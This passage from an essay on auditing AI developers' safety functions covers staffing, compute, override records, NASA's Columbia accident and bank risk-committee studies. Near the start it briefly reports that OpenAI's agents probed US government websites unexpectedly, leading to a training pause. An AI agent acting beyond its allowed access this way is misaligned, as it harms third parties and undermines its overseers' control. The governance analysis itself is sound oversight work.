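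Staff took about five times as long as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for suspected security breaches, though that limit may not have applied to this alert. An auditor would want to know who was on duty, whether they believed they had the authority to stop the run, and whom they contacted first.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided never to resume training the model involved. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came only hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Outside pressure and internal safety advice again favored the same decision, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

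OpenAI has since described a mechanism that stops a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This would be a big improvement if the delay in September was technical, but a smaller one if it happened because staff were unsure whether to stop. If a safety engineer on a night shift can give the order without asking a research manager, the safety function has real power to delay work.

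### What the pauses cost

A decision to stop is better evidence of the safety function's authority if the developer lost a lot by stopping, because executives had more reason to refuse. OpenAI says that pausing its most capable models hurt it competitively, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). An auditor could estimate such losses from idle chips and late launches. If Developer A stopped half of its research compute for two weeks, it would give up about 12 million of its 600 million yearly research chip-hours. It would lose much less if it moved the chips to other projects.

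Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. A delay that doesn't follow a public scandal may be stronger evidence that the safety team has authority, but an auditor would still need to find out who asked for the delay.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of test results changing a launch. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that the company's researchers had raised the safety concerns behind the decision. However, OpenAI probably gave up little by cancelling, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to reuse the same base model for later versions.

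### The new stage reviews

OpenAI's three-stage process includes a safety review before a model advances, which could give the safety function more regular influence than pauses do. Its value depends on who can stop a model from advancing. *Managing frontier AI risk* says that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee. The word "may" allows a model to advance without either body reviewing it.

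OpenAI's separate guidelines for safety cases during training are more demanding. They include recording dissent and getting approval from senior leaders, whom thezvi lists as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If each of them can refuse, the head of safety has a veto over training. But two of the three are research leaders, and the head of safety systems reports to an executive who runs both research and safety. thezvi would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, so that approval doesn't depend on one level of management. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, so an auditor shouldn't assume every training run has one.

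An auditor could test both processes by asking for every review since each process began, including drafts and dissents, and counting how many led to a model being sent back. If no model has ever been sent back, the process may just be new, or the developers may be fixing problems before the review. If that is still true after a year of frequent launches, the auditor should pick a model that passed narrowly and ask each approver what result would have made them refuse.

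## What NASA and banks show about weak and strong control functions

The tests so far are based on the assumption that accidents become less likely when the people who check for danger have their own money, rank and authority. AI developers haven't existed long enough to show whether this is true. NASA and American banks have much longer records. NASA's includes a thoroughly investigated failure, and the banks' records contain enough data for statistical analysis.

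### How the shuttle programme bought its own safety checks

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the heat protection on a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

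Shuttle safety staff depended largely on the shuttle programme for their funding. NASA's programmes "bought" safety services from its space centres, so a programme with less money bought less checking, and safety experts depended on the managers they oversaw for their livelihoods. The shuttle programme manager, who was responsible for overall shuttle safety, had only one person on the safety staff. An official at Johnson Space Center held four roles at once across headquarters, the centre and the programme, and had to independently assess their own work.

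Safety staff also couldn't do their own detailed analyses. They had to accept the programme's engineering or argue against people who had more information. During Columbia's last flight, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the damaged area. Programme managers refused, so the team had to try to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. An AI evaluator is in much the same position if they must prove that a model is dangerous before they get the compute to test it.

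NASA's list of hazards included 4,222 that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them (77%), and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. An auditor at an AI developer could ask for every standing exception to the safety rules and the date each was last reviewed.

Outside reviewers had criticised the safety staff's dependence long before Columbia, so the board's criticism can't be dismissed as hindsight, even though the shuttle had flown safely many times under similar arrangements. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created an office at headquarters but left safety work dependent on other programmes and centres for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, urged NASA to fund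 safety centrally, but NASA never did. Two more reviews, in 1999 and 2002, found that the safety function still wasn't independent enough.

In its first briefings to the board, NASA said its safety culture allowed any employee to stop work at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that this did not reflect reality. An auditor who had relied on those briefings would have given NASA a good report.

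### What the board recommended and what NASA did

The board wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would set the shuttle's technical standards and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also recommended that the headquarters safety office have its own resources and direct authority over all shuttle safety staff.

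Under this arrangement, a programme manager couldn't buy fewer checks to save money or waive a standard to get back on schedule. To see whether the hypothetical Developer A has similar protection, the auditor can find out whose budget covers the evaluators' salaries and compute. If each product team pays for its own model's tests, a product manager can shorten them without overriding anyone.

The board pointed to organisations that already worked this way. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, whereas members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve for one. The Aerospace Corporation independently checks US Air Force launches, which failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive, but the board chose organisations it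 already knew had succeeded. Commercial rockets may also have failed more often for other reasons, such as newer designs.

NASA then created independent engineering capacity and flew the shuttle again in July 2005, according to btw.media. An independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before that flight. The shuttle then shed another large piece of foam, from a different part of the tank, and NASA paused flights again for a redesign. The board had already said it had "no confidence" that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

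The shuttle flew 22 more times after the Columbia accident, the last in 2011, without losing another crew. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked. The programme had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-thirds chance of completing 22 more safely.

It is also unclear from the Columbia case how much harm came from the safety staff's dependence and how much from a general lack of money. The space policy scholar John Logsdon told PBS that the shuttle programme's budget and workforce each shrank by 40% in the 1990s. Central funding would not have helped much if headquarters had cut that too.

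### The bank study

One accident can show how a weak control function fails, but finding out whether strong ones do better requires comparing many organisations. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013) covers 72 listed bank holding companies (companies that own banks). They were all among the 100 largest in the United States at the end of 2007, and together they held 78% of the banking system's assets. The study scores each company's risk management for 1994–2009 and compares the scores with results for 1995–2010.

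The score, called the Risk Management Index, has six parts:

- whether the bank has a chief risk officer, or someone equivalent, responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether that person is among the five highest-paid executives
- the chief risk officer's pay, excluding stock and options, divided by the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee has experience in banking or finance
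- whether the committee met more often than the average bank's committee that year

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six parts using principal component analysis, a statistical method that chooses weights so that a single number captures as much of the parts' variation as possible. The method sets the weights, so researchers don't have to guess which part matters most. But the weights depend on how the parts vary together, so a part with a large weight doesn't necessarily do more to reduce risk.

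The main outcome was tail risk, defined as the average loss on a bank's shares over its worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. This loss averaged 4.7%. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year, equivalent to a loss of about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, the same difference in the index was associated with 13.2% lower tail risk, equivalent to a loss of about 4.1%. A higher index was also associated with higher profits relative to assets.

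Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index in 2005–2006 had 10.6% lower tail risk during the financial crisis of 2007–2008, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns. They also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that result disappeared after a fuller adjustment for bank size.

Outside the crisis years, the study found no link between the index and share returns. Investors apparently didn't reward strong risk management until there was a crisis. An AI developer's executives could face the same problem, because in a year without incidents they see the cost of the safety function but not the harm it prevents.

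### Whether cautious banks explain the results

Caution might lead a bank both to take fewer risks and to give its risk officer a high rank. If so, promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank might achieve nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this worry. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in later years, and they didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change and affects both its risk-taking and its risk management.

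Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of any permanent trait, including a cautious culture. But a bank might become more cautious and promote its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore used an instrumental variable, something that would change a bank's index without otherwise affecting its risk. They chose the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. A higher index was still linked to lower tail risk, but the link was statistically significant only at the 10% level. The method also assumes that the other banks' changes have no other connection to a bank's later risk, which is debatable because banks of similar size often face the same markets and supervisors.

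In another model, which accounted for each bank's past tail risk, a higher index also went with lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli seem right to conclude that changes in caution can't explain the whole result, but that separating the two explanations is very difficult.

The evidence for the pay ratio alone is weaker. Ellul and Yerramilli's *Internet Appendix* (2012) reports no statistically significant link between the ratio and tail risk once each bank is compared with itself over time. Two alternative versions of the whole index also lost significance in that comparison. During the crisis, banks with a higher pay ratio had higher profits, but the experience and activity of the board's risk committee better predicted fewer bad loans and lower tail risk.

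### What happened when the law required risk committees

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Most already had one, as Stulz (2021) noted when summarising an early version of a study of the change. The published version, *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026), reports that banks forced to create a committee did not become less risky. But banks that had voluntarily set one up before the law had lower risk, especially if its members had more expertise in risk.

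This result qualifies the earlier study by suggesting that some of the benefit comes from being the kind of bank that wants a risk committee, and that a regulator can't produce that part by requiring one. In interviews, Stulz and colleagues found that the committees did actively monitor management, but that tasks required by regulators limited this work. An AI developer's new safety committee could likewise spend most of its meetings approving documents that the law requires. An auditor should therefore give a committee more credit if the developer created it before anyone demanded it, and should check how much of its agenda concerns actual decisions.

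A bank with strong risk management on paper can still suffer a large loss. JPMorgan Chase had a board risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). Its score for 2005–2006 was the fifth highest of the 72 companies in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample. One loss doesn't refute an average across many banks, but it is a good reason not to treat a high score as a guarantee against large losses.

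### Calculating the pay ratio at an AI developer

The pay ratio is still worth calculating because it takes little effort and is hard to inflate without paying someone more. It also fits the Justice Department's advice to compare compliance staff's pay with that of other important functions. But AI developers pay senior staff heavily in stock, so the result depends a lot on how the auditor defines pay.

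Suppose Developer A's head of safety receives $600,000 in salary and bonus and $2.4 million in stock, for a total of $3 million. The chief executive receives $1 million in cash and $9 million in stock. The head of product receives $800,000 in cash and $5.2 million in stock.

| Head of safety's pay compared with | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, bank study's definition | $0.6m ÷ $10m | 6% |
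| Chief executive, cash only | $0.6m ÷ $1m | 60% |
| Chief executive, total pay | $3m ÷ $10m | 30% |
| Head of product, total pay | $3m ÷ $6m | 50% |

The bank study left out the risk officer's stock because a risk officer who holds a lot of it may have less reason to restrain risky but profitable behaviour. The same concern applies here, since 80% of the head of safety's pay is in stock that could rise after a successful launch. But excluding stock from only the head of safety's side of the ratio makes the role look far less important than total pay suggests.

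The comparison with the head of product is probably the most useful. Some founding chief executives take almost no salary because they already own much of the company. If Developer A's chief executive took $100,000 and no new stock, the head of safety's total pay would be 30 times as high, but that ratio would not reflect their relative rank. The auditor should report total pay and cash pay separately.

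The bank study's average ratio of 31.3% isn't a suitable target for AI developers. American companies had to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, and the chief risk officer was among them in just 20.5% of the study's yearly observations. For the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli used a substitute, usually a figure just below the fifth-highest-paid executive's ratio. The true average for risk officers was therefore probably lower. An auditor with payroll access can use actual pay instead.

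### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

The bank study had 1,007 yearly observations covering two financial crises, along with daily share prices and standard reports to regulators. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine AI developers, so three years of data would provide 27 observations. Suppose that half came from developers whose strong safety functions halved the yearly chance of a serious incident, from 10% to 5%. Researchers would expect about 0.7 incidents at those developers and 1.4 at the others, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

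Counting incidents would also be misleading because a good safety team finds more of them, so a developer with 200 safety staff could easily have a worse public record than one with two. A bad loan eventually costs a bank money whether or not the risk officer noticed it. But if an AI model deceives its users and nobody at the company is looking, the company may report no incidents at all.

Share prices wouldn't solve this problem, even for publicly traded developers. They mostly reflect harm to the company's owners, while the worst harm from a dangerous model could fall on people with no connection to the company. Some dangers that evaluators test for have also never happened, so past losses can't show which safety teams are good at preventing them.

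Bank risk officers also have outside support. Supervisors examine large banks regularly, and detailed rules limit how much risk a bank can take. An executive who ignores the risk officer may have to explain that decision to a supervisor, whereas overriding an AI developer's head of safety may have no outside consequence. The same rank and pay could therefore give a head of safety less influence than a risk officer. A strong internal team may also matter more at an AI developer, because fewer outsiders would catch its mistakes. We can't tell from the bank data which effect is larger.

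The lesson from NASA probably applies more directly, because any organisation can put managers under pressure to launch, which gives them a reason to spend less on checking. This supports examining who funds the evaluators and who can grant exceptions, but it doesn't show how much safer changing either would make a developer.

Better evidence would require measuring outcomes that occur more often than disasters. For every launch, a regulator could record whether outsiders found a dangerous ability in the first month that the developer's evaluators had missed, whether the company later had to restrict the model, and how long it took to fix any serious gap in its safeguards. If the regulator also collected staffing, compute and pay data in a standard form, researchers could eventually test whether better-resourced evaluators miss less. They would need to adjust for the amount of outside testing,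 since popular models attract far more of it than obscure ones.

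## Combining the tests into a verdict

Until regulators collect that kind of data, an auditor has to judge each developer from mixed results. Counting passes doesn't work, because some tests are so easy that almost every company passes.

### What makes a test informative

A test is informative if a well-resourced safety function usually passes it and a nominal one usually fails. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes a method for arguing that a system is safe, similarly requires evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. In one of its examples, a report that a system passed a certain number of tests proves very little unless it also rules out failures along the way, because even an unreliable system will eventually pass that many.

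Suppose that 99% of real safety functions and 95% of nominal ones have a named team. Finding a named team multiplies the odds that the function is real by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or 1.04. An auditor who began at a 50% chance would move to 51%. Now suppose that 70% of real safety functions, but only 10% of nominal ones, have caused a documented delay that cost the company money. Finding such a delay multiplies the odds by 7, which takes the auditor from 50% to 87.5%. A more suspicious auditor who began at 20% would move to 64%.

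These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured how often real and nominal safety functions pass each test. The result also depends heavily on the percentages chosen. If 20% of nominal functions had caused a costly delay, finding such a delay would multiply the odds that a function is real by only 3.5. That would still be far more informative than finding a named team.

Failing a test lowers the odds. If the auditor looks for a costly delay and finds none, the odds fall to a third of what they were (0.30 ÷ 0.90), so a 50% chance becomes 25%. If there is no named team, they fall to a fifth (0.01 ÷ 0.05), and 50% becomes 17%. Finding a named team, however, barely raises the odds. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) calls this a hoop test: a hypothesis has to pass it to stay under consideration, but passing doesn't confirm it. A costly delay is closer to his smoking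 gun test, which strongly supports a hypothesis when the evidence is found but doesn't refute it when the evidence is missing.

Finding no delayed launches is much weaker evidence if the auditor would probably have missed one anyway. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* gives the example of feeling for change in your pocket, where finding none is strong evidence that there is none. Searching an incomplete set of launch files is more like searching a house for one coin, where the coin is easy to miss. The auditor should also check whether safety staff had any reason to ask for a delay, because a company that launched only two minor updates may never have needed one.

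### Why related tests can't be multiplied

An auditor can multiply two tests' effects on the odds only if the tests are independent, and tests of the same company rarely are. Medical researchers have the same problem with tests for the same disease. In *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, a model that treated five tests for a bacterial infection as independent predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five, but 69 did.

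Suppose the auditor finds a costly delay and also finds that executives removed a risky feature because the safety team objected to it. If 70% of real safety functions and 10% of nominal ones pass each test, then each finding alone multiplies the odds that the function is real by 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7. If the tests were independent, the two findings together would multiply the odds by 49, and an auditor who began at even odds would be 98% sure that the function is real. But a company with a nominal safety function might do both after a public scandal, in which case the tests aren't independent. Suppose that, among functions with a costly delay, 80% of the real ones and 50% of the nominal ones also got a feature removed. The removed feature then multiplies the odds by only 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. Together the findings multiply the odds by about 11, and the auditor should be 92% sure.

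Combining several records of one event takes even more care. Board minutes and two interviews about the same delay make it more certain that the delay happened, but they are still evidence of only one delay.

### Ranking the tests

The table ranks eight tests by how much a pass should raise the odds that a safety function is real. The percentages are invented, so the order matters more than the exact numbers.

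| Test | Real functions that pass | Nominal functions that pass | Odds after a pass | Odds after a fail | Difficulty of faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety request caused a costly delay | 70% | 10% | × 7 | × 0.33 | Hard: the company has to lose money |
| Evaluators had enough person-days before recent launches | 60% | 10% | × 6 | × 0.44 | Hard: payroll and access logs have to agree |
| Safety and product jobs of similar size wait equally long for chips | 75% | 20% | × 3.8 | × 0.31 | Fairly hard: software records the waits |
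| Executives gave written reasons for nearly all overrides | 80% | 30% | × 2.7 | × 0.29 | Moderate: someone can write them later |
| Research and evaluation have many full-time equivalents | 60% | 30% | × 2 | × 0.57 | Moderate: the company can relabel staff |
| The head of safety meets directors alone | 85% | 50% | × 1.7 | × 0.30 | Easy: a meeting costs almost nothing |
| The company has pledged money or compute | 70% | 60% | × 1.2 | × 0.75 | Very easy |
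| A named safety team exists | 99% | 95% | × 1.04 | × 0.20 | Very easy |

How hard each test is to fake needs its own column because companies learn what auditors look for. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits are subject to Goodhart's Law, meaning that when a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure and neglect what it was supposed to track. If 40% of nominal safety functions could point to a staged delay, finding a delay would multiply the odds by 1.75 instead of 7. An auditor should therefore spend most of the time on tests that are hard to fake, and sample different weeks and launches each year.

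### Ways to pass on paper

Prosecutors following U.S. Department of Justice guidance ask whether a compliance programme is only a "paper program". An AI developer can create a paper safety programme in at least five ways, each of which leaves evidence.

A developer can relabel product work as safety work. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a scheme that cut a company's tax rate if its research spending reached a set share of sales. Many companies reported a share at or just above the threshold, and the researchers estimate that 24.2% of the reported research was relabeled spending. They detected this because other administrative costs dropped sharply at the same threshold. An auditor can look for a similar pattern. If the safety function gains 50 people in the month that product teams lose 50, and those people's tasks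 haven't changed, the company has only relabeled them. If a company promised a 10% safety share and reports exactly 10%, that also deserves a closer look.

Another is to count part-time staff in full. Besides converting their time to FTEs, the auditor can add up each person's time across every team that claims them. If one engineer's total is 175%, two departments are counting the same hours. Self-reported staffing is unreliable even in a heavily inspected industry. The McKnight's article *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* describes research in which 70% of US nursing homes had reported more staff than their payroll data showed. Some of the gap may arise because the two systems count hours differently, but no inspector checks an AI developer's own headcount.

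A developer can also give its safety teams compute that is of little use, such as old chips or time that any product job can interrupt. To check for this, the auditor can read the scheduler logs and also submit the same small job from a safety account and a product account at a random hour, then compare when each finishes.

Hiring or recalling staff just before an audit is harder to spot in an annual total. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) used daily payroll data to track staffing at US nursing homes around inspections, which are supposed to be unannounced. On the peak day, the average home added 10.2 hours of nurses' work and 6.6 hours of nurse assistants' work. Homes also admitted 9% fewer patients, which made their staffing look better without any hiring. Staff hours returned to normal the day after the inspection ended. A developer could similarly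 recall its evaluators from product launches for the audit, or avoid launching anything that month so that the evaluators look less busy.

The remedy is to use daily records for the whole year. The US government's old staffing rating for nursing homes used what the homes reported for the two weeks before an inspection, according to California Healthline. The daily payroll reports that replaced those figures showed that a quarter of homes had no registered nurse at work on at least one day in three months.

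Inspections that companies can prepare for still have some value. Chen and Dillender found that going to a home with an above-median inspection rating cut patients' 90-day mortality by 0.8 percentage points, so the ratings distinguished better homes from worse ones even though they probably exaggerated the quality of care. By analogy, an audit that developers can prepare for might rank them correctly and still be wrong about whether any of them has enough evaluators.

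Finally, a developer can stage a delay that does it no harm. It might announce that it postponed a launch for safety when the product wasn't ready, or postpone a minor model that few customers wanted. The auditor should find the engineering team's last status report before the safety request. If the team was already three weeks behind, a two-week safety delay didn't push back the launch. Checking what happened during those two weeks also helps, because a genuine safety delay should include some extra testing or a new safeguard.

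### The findings on Developer A

Developer A, a hypothetical company, passes the two easiest tests because it has a named safety team and has pledged compute. It fails the tests on evaluators' time and on written reasons for overrides. An auditor would report these as four separate findings.

| Area | Finding | Confidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | The company claims that 12% of employees work on safety; 4.5% work in research and evaluation | High | Some jobs are hard to classify |
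| Resources | It promised safety 10% of research compute and delivered 3% | High that it broke the promise, moderate that the figure is 3% | The logs may omit some training runs |
| Evaluation | Evaluators can do 44% of the work that a release needs | High that they fall short, moderate on how far | The need is an estimate |
| Authority | Executives overrode 7 of 12 objections, 5 of them without written reasons | Moderate | Some objections may never have reached the log |

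Some of the doubts would strengthen the case against the company if they proved right. If the compute logs omit a large capability run, safety's true share of compute is below 3%. Any unrecorded objections would probably have had less effect than the ones staff wrote down.

Describing confidence in words is less precise than giving a percentage, but probably more honest. *Assurance 2.0* cites a review of 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument, all of which could produce implausible results. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) also found numerical confidence hard to establish, although trying to estimate it can improve the argument.

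Their calculations do show why an auditor should be slow to declare a whole company sound. To be 95% confident in a small argument with seven parts, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part. If the doubts were independent, an auditor who was 90% sure that each of Developer A's four areas was sound would be only 66% sure that all four were. An unfavourable verdict is easier to support because it needs only one serious weakness.

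### Why an average score would hide a fatal weakness

Suppose another invented company, Developer E, scores 90 out of 100 for staff, resources and evaluation, but 10 for authority because its chief executive ignores every objection. Its average of 70 sounds respectable, but the company would launch a model even if its evaluators proved it was dangerous.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that averaging lets a surplus in one area make up for a deficit in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, penalises low scores more heavily but would still give Developer E a score of 52. The handbook recommends other methods when one goal can't substitute for another.

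Financial auditors have a stricter rule. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a listed company's financial controls, an auditor can't call the controls effective if they have a single material weakness, even when the accounts contain no material error. A resourcing audit could likewise call a weakness fatal, even if no incident has occurred so far, when that weakness alone would let a dangerous model launch untested or against advice that no one had answered.

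Averaging makes more sense within an area, where resources can partly replace each other. Developer A, for example, could do more of its testing if it had either more evaluators or more days. A single score is also easier for the public to compare. An auditor who has to publish one should print the four findings beside it and cap the score at the lowest of them.

Averages can also count one problem twice. Developer A's 14 missing evaluators reduce both its available staff and its capacity for testing, so two scores would fall for the same reason. The auditor should report the shortage once and list both effects.

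### The written finding and remedies

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit report give its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They would let the company correct factual errors first, and would attach conditions under which the conclusions stop being valid. A finding on Developer A could read:

> We examined one year of payroll, compute, evaluation and launch records at moderate assurance. Developer A employs many people who do real safety work, and it delayed one launch at their request. However, its evaluators cannot complete the necessary tests before a launch, and we consider their separation from product work nominal under the current release schedule. Sixteen evaluators with ten working days can do 44% of the work we estimate is needed, or 76% on a much more generous estimate. The company promised 10% of its research compute to safety and delivered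 3%. Executives overrode seven of twelve formal objections and recorded reasons for two, but we did not assess whether the overrides were correct. The public figure of 240 safety staff is unreliable because it counts part-time staff in full. Our verdict lapses if the company reorganises its safety teams, changes its safety framework or trains a substantially more capable model.

The remedies should be specific enough that another auditor could check them.

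| Remedy | Deadline | Evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|
| Return the 8 evaluators on loan and give the team the final model 20 working days before launch | Next major launch | Project records, model access logs |
| Give safety 15 million full-speed chip-hours a quarter that other jobs can't interrupt | End of next quarter | Scheduler logs |
| Send the board a written answer to any unresolved safety objection before launching | Immediately | Dated launch files, board minutes |
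| Publish safety staff in FTEs, with research and evaluation listed separately | One month | Corrected public statement |

Returning the 8 evaluators would bring the team to 24. In 20 days they could work 480 person-days, a third more than the 360 required, which leaves room for illness and failed tests. The company should also fill its six vacant evaluation posts, but the next launch shouldn't depend on how quickly the company can hire virologists.

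The auditor should return to check whether the remedies worked. Financial auditing has a standard for this, the PCAOB's *AS 6115*, under which a company can ask an auditor to report whether an earlier weakness still exists. For Developer A, returning after two more major launches would be sensible. Appointing a new committee should not count as a remedy unless evaluators have also received the model earlier than before.

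### Facts that would change the verdict

Before publishing, the auditor could ask a colleague to argue for the opposite conclusion. *Assurance 2.0* suggests giving this job to a different team, which may think of objections that the original team missed.

The most important new fact would be that Developer A's evaluators had already done much of the work on an earlier version of the model. If access logs and test results showed 200 person-days of earlier testing that still applied to the final model, only 160 would remain. Sixteen evaluators could do exactly that much work in 10 days. The finding on evaluation would change from a serious shortfall to a tight schedule, and the auditor would have to withdraw the word "nominal".

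The cost of Developer A's one delayed launch could change the finding on authority. With the invented percentages above, a costly delay would multiply the odds of real authority by 7, while a delay that wasn't costly would cut them to a third. That 21-fold difference justifies spending several days on the launch file. The verdict would get much worse if one of the five unexplained overrides had let a model launch with a known dangerous ability and no safeguard against it.

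Knowing how much of their promised compute the product teams received would also help the auditor. If they too received less than a third, Developer A would have a general shortage of chips, and the auditor couldn't call the treatment of safety unfair, though the evaluators would still need more compute.

Some increases in safety staffing shouldn't change the verdict. If Developer A hired 100 more safeguards engineers, its advertised safety share would rise from 12% to 16%, but its evaluators could still do only 44% of the work.

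### A developer with 40 employees

Percentages are nearly useless at a company with 40 employees, because each person is 2.5% of the staff. Under Department of Justice guidance, a small organisation may use less formality and fewer resources. An auditor shouldn't expect a safety committee or a separate budget, and messages between colleagues can serve as the decision log.

The amount of testing needed depends on the model, not on the size of the company. If a 40-person developer trained a model that needed 360 person-days of evaluation, the work would occupy the whole company for nine days, and few of the staff would be qualified to do it. The developer would need to pay outside evaluators, share the work with a partner or limit the release. If it had only adapted another company's model, it could rely on some of that company's tests and concentrate on what it had changed.

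People at a small company will have several jobs, so the auditor should mainly check that whoever judges a model's safety didn't also build it and won't earn a bonus for launching it. Founders can easily overrule everyone, which is why the PCAOB considers controls on management override especially important at smaller companies. An outside director with the power to delay a launch would be a cheap and fairly strong control.

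The missing-delay test also needs different numbers. If the company launches one model a year, perhaps 20% of real safety functions and 3% of nominal ones would have caused a costly delay. Finding such a delay would still multiply the odds that the function is real by almost 7, but finding none would lower them by only about a fifth.

### An outsider with public evidence

An outside researcher can use the same four headings but will often have to write "not established" under them. Most public evidence, such as team names and pledges, comes from the bottom of the ranking. Silence is weak evidence, because most developers don't publish their staffing. If 80% of companies with real safety functions and 90% of those with nominal ones stayed silent, a company's silence would lower the odds that its safety function is real by only 11%. An auditor with a right to see the records can draw a much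 stronger conclusion from a refusal to share them.

Public evidence about launches is more useful. A safety function that exists in name only would rarely cause an event like OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. But because the company probably lost little by cancelling, an outsider might reasonably double the odds instead of multiplying them by 7. Comparing published testing dates with launch dates can also help.

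The outsider can also ask the company how many working days its own evaluators had with the final version of each of its last three major models before launch. The company could answer this without revealing a trade secret.
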